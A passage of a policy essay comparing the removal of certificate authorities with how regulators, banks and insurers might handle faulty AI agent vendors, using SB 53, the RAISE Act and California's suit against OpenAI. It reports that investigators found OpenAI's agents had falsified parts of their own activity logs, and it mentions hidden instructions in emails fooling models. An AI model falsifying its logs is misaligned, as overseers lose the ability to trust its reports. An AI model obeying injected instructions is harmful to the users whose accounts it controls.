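California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, reports that he had subpoenaed OpenAI by 2 October. The state sued on 16 November, four months after Hugging Face's announcement. Lecher (2026), in *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI*, reports that California accuses the company of unfair competition and is asking a court to impose civil penalties and order changes to its business practices. Before the lawsuit, OpenAI had promised better isolation and more monitoring of its tests.

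Although four months is fast for a lawsuit, it is slow for a gatekeeper. The delay does let OpenAI answer the accusations before a judge decides, a right Entrust and TrustCor did not have when browser makers removed them.

### Who may read an incident report?

Browser makers could act early partly because certificate authorities had to report even small faults publicly. Two American states now require incident reports from the developers of the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them 72 hours. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, both laws require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

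New York's clock also starts earlier in one respect. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), it starts once the developer knows enough to have a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so the developer can't gain time by delaying its formal conclusion.

A reporting deadline is useful only for incidents that must be reported. A state official told a hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to Mission Local. The reportable incidents listed by the National Law Review include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get past safety controls. METR and Redwood Research found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, which sounds like such deception, but the law makes an exception for safety evaluations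 like the one OpenAI was running.

The threshold for catastrophe is very high, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Fortune, 2026). If a faulty agent lost €5,000 for each of 100,000 companies, the €500 million total would still fall below it.

The reports also go to very different readers:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Certificate authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they must report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Any breach of the rules |
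| Who reads the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which may share it with other parts of government | A state office, which may do the same | Anyone |
| Who may question it in public | Nobody has a right to | Nobody has a right to | Anyone with a Bugzilla account |
| What the public receives | A yearly summary without names, from January 2027 | A yearly summary without names, from January 2028 | The report and the correspondence about it |
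| What can follow | Civil penalties | Civil penalties | Anything from an extra audit to removal from browsers |

Nothing filed under SB 53 appears to have become public. The legal text on Counsel Stack exempts the reports from California's public records law. The first summary, which will not identify the AI models involved (CalMatters, 2025), is due on 1 January 2027, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* listed none as filed in August. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many reports, if any, developers have sent the state. The chair of the committee that held the August hearing said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

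Members of the public can also file reports through a portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must review developers' reports but may ignore the public's. A researcher like Wayne, who found eMudhra's weak keys, could send in evidence and never learn whether anyone had read it.

Most public information about the Hugging Face attack comes from the two companies and from the investigators OpenAI let in. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood could study only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Reviewers on Bugzilla would have started with those questions, since they asked eMudhra about its previous incidents even over a two-day paperwork delay.

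Some secrecy is justified, because a report may describe a flaw that other attackers could use. The eMudhra case suggests that a short delay can be enough, since Mozilla announced the problem three days after blocking the weak keys. Trade secrets are harder to handle, because a developer may want to protect them for years. But a developer could leave training details out of a report and still disclose what the model did, whom it affected and when the developer noticed.

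SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so outsiders can compare a company's conduct with its promises. Fortune reports that in February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a programming model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI rejected the accusation. Anyone can read the framework and form a view, but nobody outside the state government can make OpenAI answer questions.

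The penalties under New York's RAISE Act are small for the companies it covers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the highest fine for a first violation at $1 million, and the law's safety duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. It could still hurt a developer's reputation if the state announces it. On 17 November, New York's attorney general created a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*.

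Both laws may change. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. But giving the government more information would help the furniture maker only if some of it became public. Its vendor probably has no duty to report anything, because it only builds on another company's model.

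### How to remove a major vendor

Removing Symantec took 21 months from the first public complaint, even though its customers could replace their certificates with almost identical ones. An agent is much harder to replace because it has access to email and bank accounts, it holds past invoices, and its users have learned what it gets wrong.

The Pentagon's experience suggests how long replacing a vendor can take. On 6 March 2026, its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 2 September. In June the Pentagon was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 11 September, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) described the transfer of classified work as nearly complete. The lawsuits may have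 contributed to the delay.

By mid-October, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, had said that the Pentagon's replacement of Anthropic's AI was finished and had not affected operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Palantir sells software to the Pentagon, so it has an interest in describing the change as smooth. The people who used Claude every day might describe it differently.

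An expert quoted in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* worried that users would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. Those with the most customised ways of working had the most to lose. The furniture maker's staff, for instance, might know that their agent confuses two suppliers with similar names, but they would have to discover the next agent's weaknesses themselves, perhaps through a wrong payment.

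Suppose the invoice vendor has thousands of customers, and their banks agree that its agent is no longer safe. A staged removal might look like this:

1. The banks publish their reasons and a final date. From that day they give the agent access to no new accounts.
2. Within a week, they stop accepting payments from the agent alone. It can still prepare a payment, but an employee has to approve each one.
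3. Customers choose a replacement and give it copies of the same invoices for a month, without the power to pay. They compare its decisions with the old agent's.
4. On the final date, the banks cancel the old agent's access. Customers have by then downloaded their records and withdrawn its access to their email.

The second step has no equivalent for certificates, which a browser either accepts or rejects. It removes most of the danger early and gives customers time to find something better. Approving 1,000 invoices a month at two minutes each would take the furniture maker about 33 hours, which is a nuisance but bearable for a few months. The approvals help only if employees read what they approve, and some will stop reading after several hundred invoices.

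A month of comparison is a limited test. By the rule of three, 1,000 invoices without a failure would show only that the new agent's failure rate is probably below 0.3%. The comparison may also miss mistakes that both agents make, especially if both vendors use the same model.

If attackers already control the agent, the banks would have to cancel its access at once, as browser makers did with eMudhra's weak keys. Customers would then pay invoices by hand. A company that has dismissed everyone who knew how to do this could miss payments, so it makes sense to practise the manual process occasionally. An agent that manages a hospital's appointments would need a better fallback than one that orders screws.

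Removing the supplier of a major model would be much harder than removing one agent vendor, because every agent built on the model would fail or change its behaviour on the same day. Some customers would not have known that they depended on the model, just as many organisations did not know which of their products contained a list of trusted root certificates.

The remaining suppliers would also need enough capacity to serve the removed supplier's customers. If three suppliers had equal shares of the market and one disappeared, each of the other two would have to grow by half. A certificate authority can issue extra certificates at little cost, but running a large model for more customers takes computers that a supplier may not have. The other models could also share the fault that caused the removal. Hidden instructions in emails can fool models from more than one company, whereas DigiCert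 did not have Symantec's problems with unsupervised partners.

All of this makes the threat of a complete refusal less credible, and a large supplier probably knows it. Limited penalties would be easier to carry out. A gatekeeper could refuse only the newest version of a model, bar the model from making payments, or demand attestation and a new audit before accepting it for sensitive work.

### Gatekeepers with something to sell

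Google makes Chrome, the most popular browser, runs a certificate authority and several certificate logs, and sells AI agents. According to the World Economic Forum, it has contributed a payment protocol for agents, meant to help shops confirm that a person authorised a purchase. If Google decided which agents could act inside Chrome, it could refuse a competitor for a fault it would forgive in its own product. It could also write rules that look fair but favour the way its own agents work.

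With certificates, competition among browser makers limits this risk, because Mozilla and Apple could keep trusting an authority that Google had removed for selfish reasons. This protection would be weaker for agents because the likely gatekeepers have overlapping interests. Microsoft sells agents and has invested in OpenAI. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and rent computers to it.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over visits that the Comet browser made to its site without identifying itself. A shop can legitimately want to know who is visiting. But Amazon also offers its own AI shopping assistant and earns a lot from advertisements that an agent would ignore. Either motive would lead Amazon to refuse the agent, so it is hard to tell them apart.

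Other gatekeepers have different conflicts. Visa and Mastercard earn fees on each purchase, so they lose income if they refuse a busy vendor. Cloudflare sells protection from unwanted bots. The Pentagon applied a label meant for security risks to a company it was negotiating terms with. Insurers may have the best incentive because they pay when an agent fails, although a high enough premium can make a bad vendor worth insuring.

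A gatekeeper with a conflict of interest can still be useful if others can check its decisions. It could publish the evidence for each refusal, apply the same written tests to its own agents, and let an outside body run those tests. Google's certificate business is at least subject to the same public incident reporting as other certificate authorities. A vendor should also be able to appeal to someone who doesn't compete with it. Chrome's root program has never offered certificate authorities such an appeal.

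### One gatekeeper or several?

Several independent gatekeepers would notice more faults than one, because a bank sees the payments, a model supplier sees the requests, and an insurer sees the claims. If each of four gatekeepers had an independent 50% chance of noticing a dangerous vendor, the chance that at least one would notice would be 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. Having several gatekeepers also limits the damage from a mistaken or political refusal, because the vendor could keep working with the others.

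But they would also make more mistakes between them. If each of the four independently had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing a sound vendor, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If a vendor needed approval from all four, any one refusal could stop it from doing business. The 5% figure is invented, and real gatekeepers' judgements would not be fully independent because they would often rely on the same reports.

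The opposite danger is that a bad vendor needs only one lenient gatekeeper. Fina's false certificates for 1.1.1.1, for example, worked only in software that relied on a more lenient root store. If one cloud marketplace refuses an agent and another sells it, the second marketplace's customers are no safer. Marketplaces competing for vendors might even relax their rules.

Rules can also conflict. An insurer might require the vendor to keep every invoice for five years as evidence, while the furniture maker's contract requires deletion after 30 days. The vendor would have to break one of these promises or give up either its insurance or its customer.

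SB 53 and the RAISE Act offer governments a partial answer. Both allow a state to designate a federal reporting rule that is roughly as strict as its own, or stricter, which developers can then follow instead. The states would then share a standard, but New York would still want its own copy of each report so that it would not have to rely on the federal government to pass the information on.

Browser makers already share rules and a common database, but each decides which certificate authorities to trust. Banks, marketplaces and insurers could begin with a shared list of confirmed incidents that names the vendor and the version of the agent. Vendors would need a way to correct false entries, since a competitor could otherwise use the list to ruin them. Each gatekeeper could still decide whether an incident justified a refusal, and the furniture maker could read the list before giving an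 agent access to its bank account.
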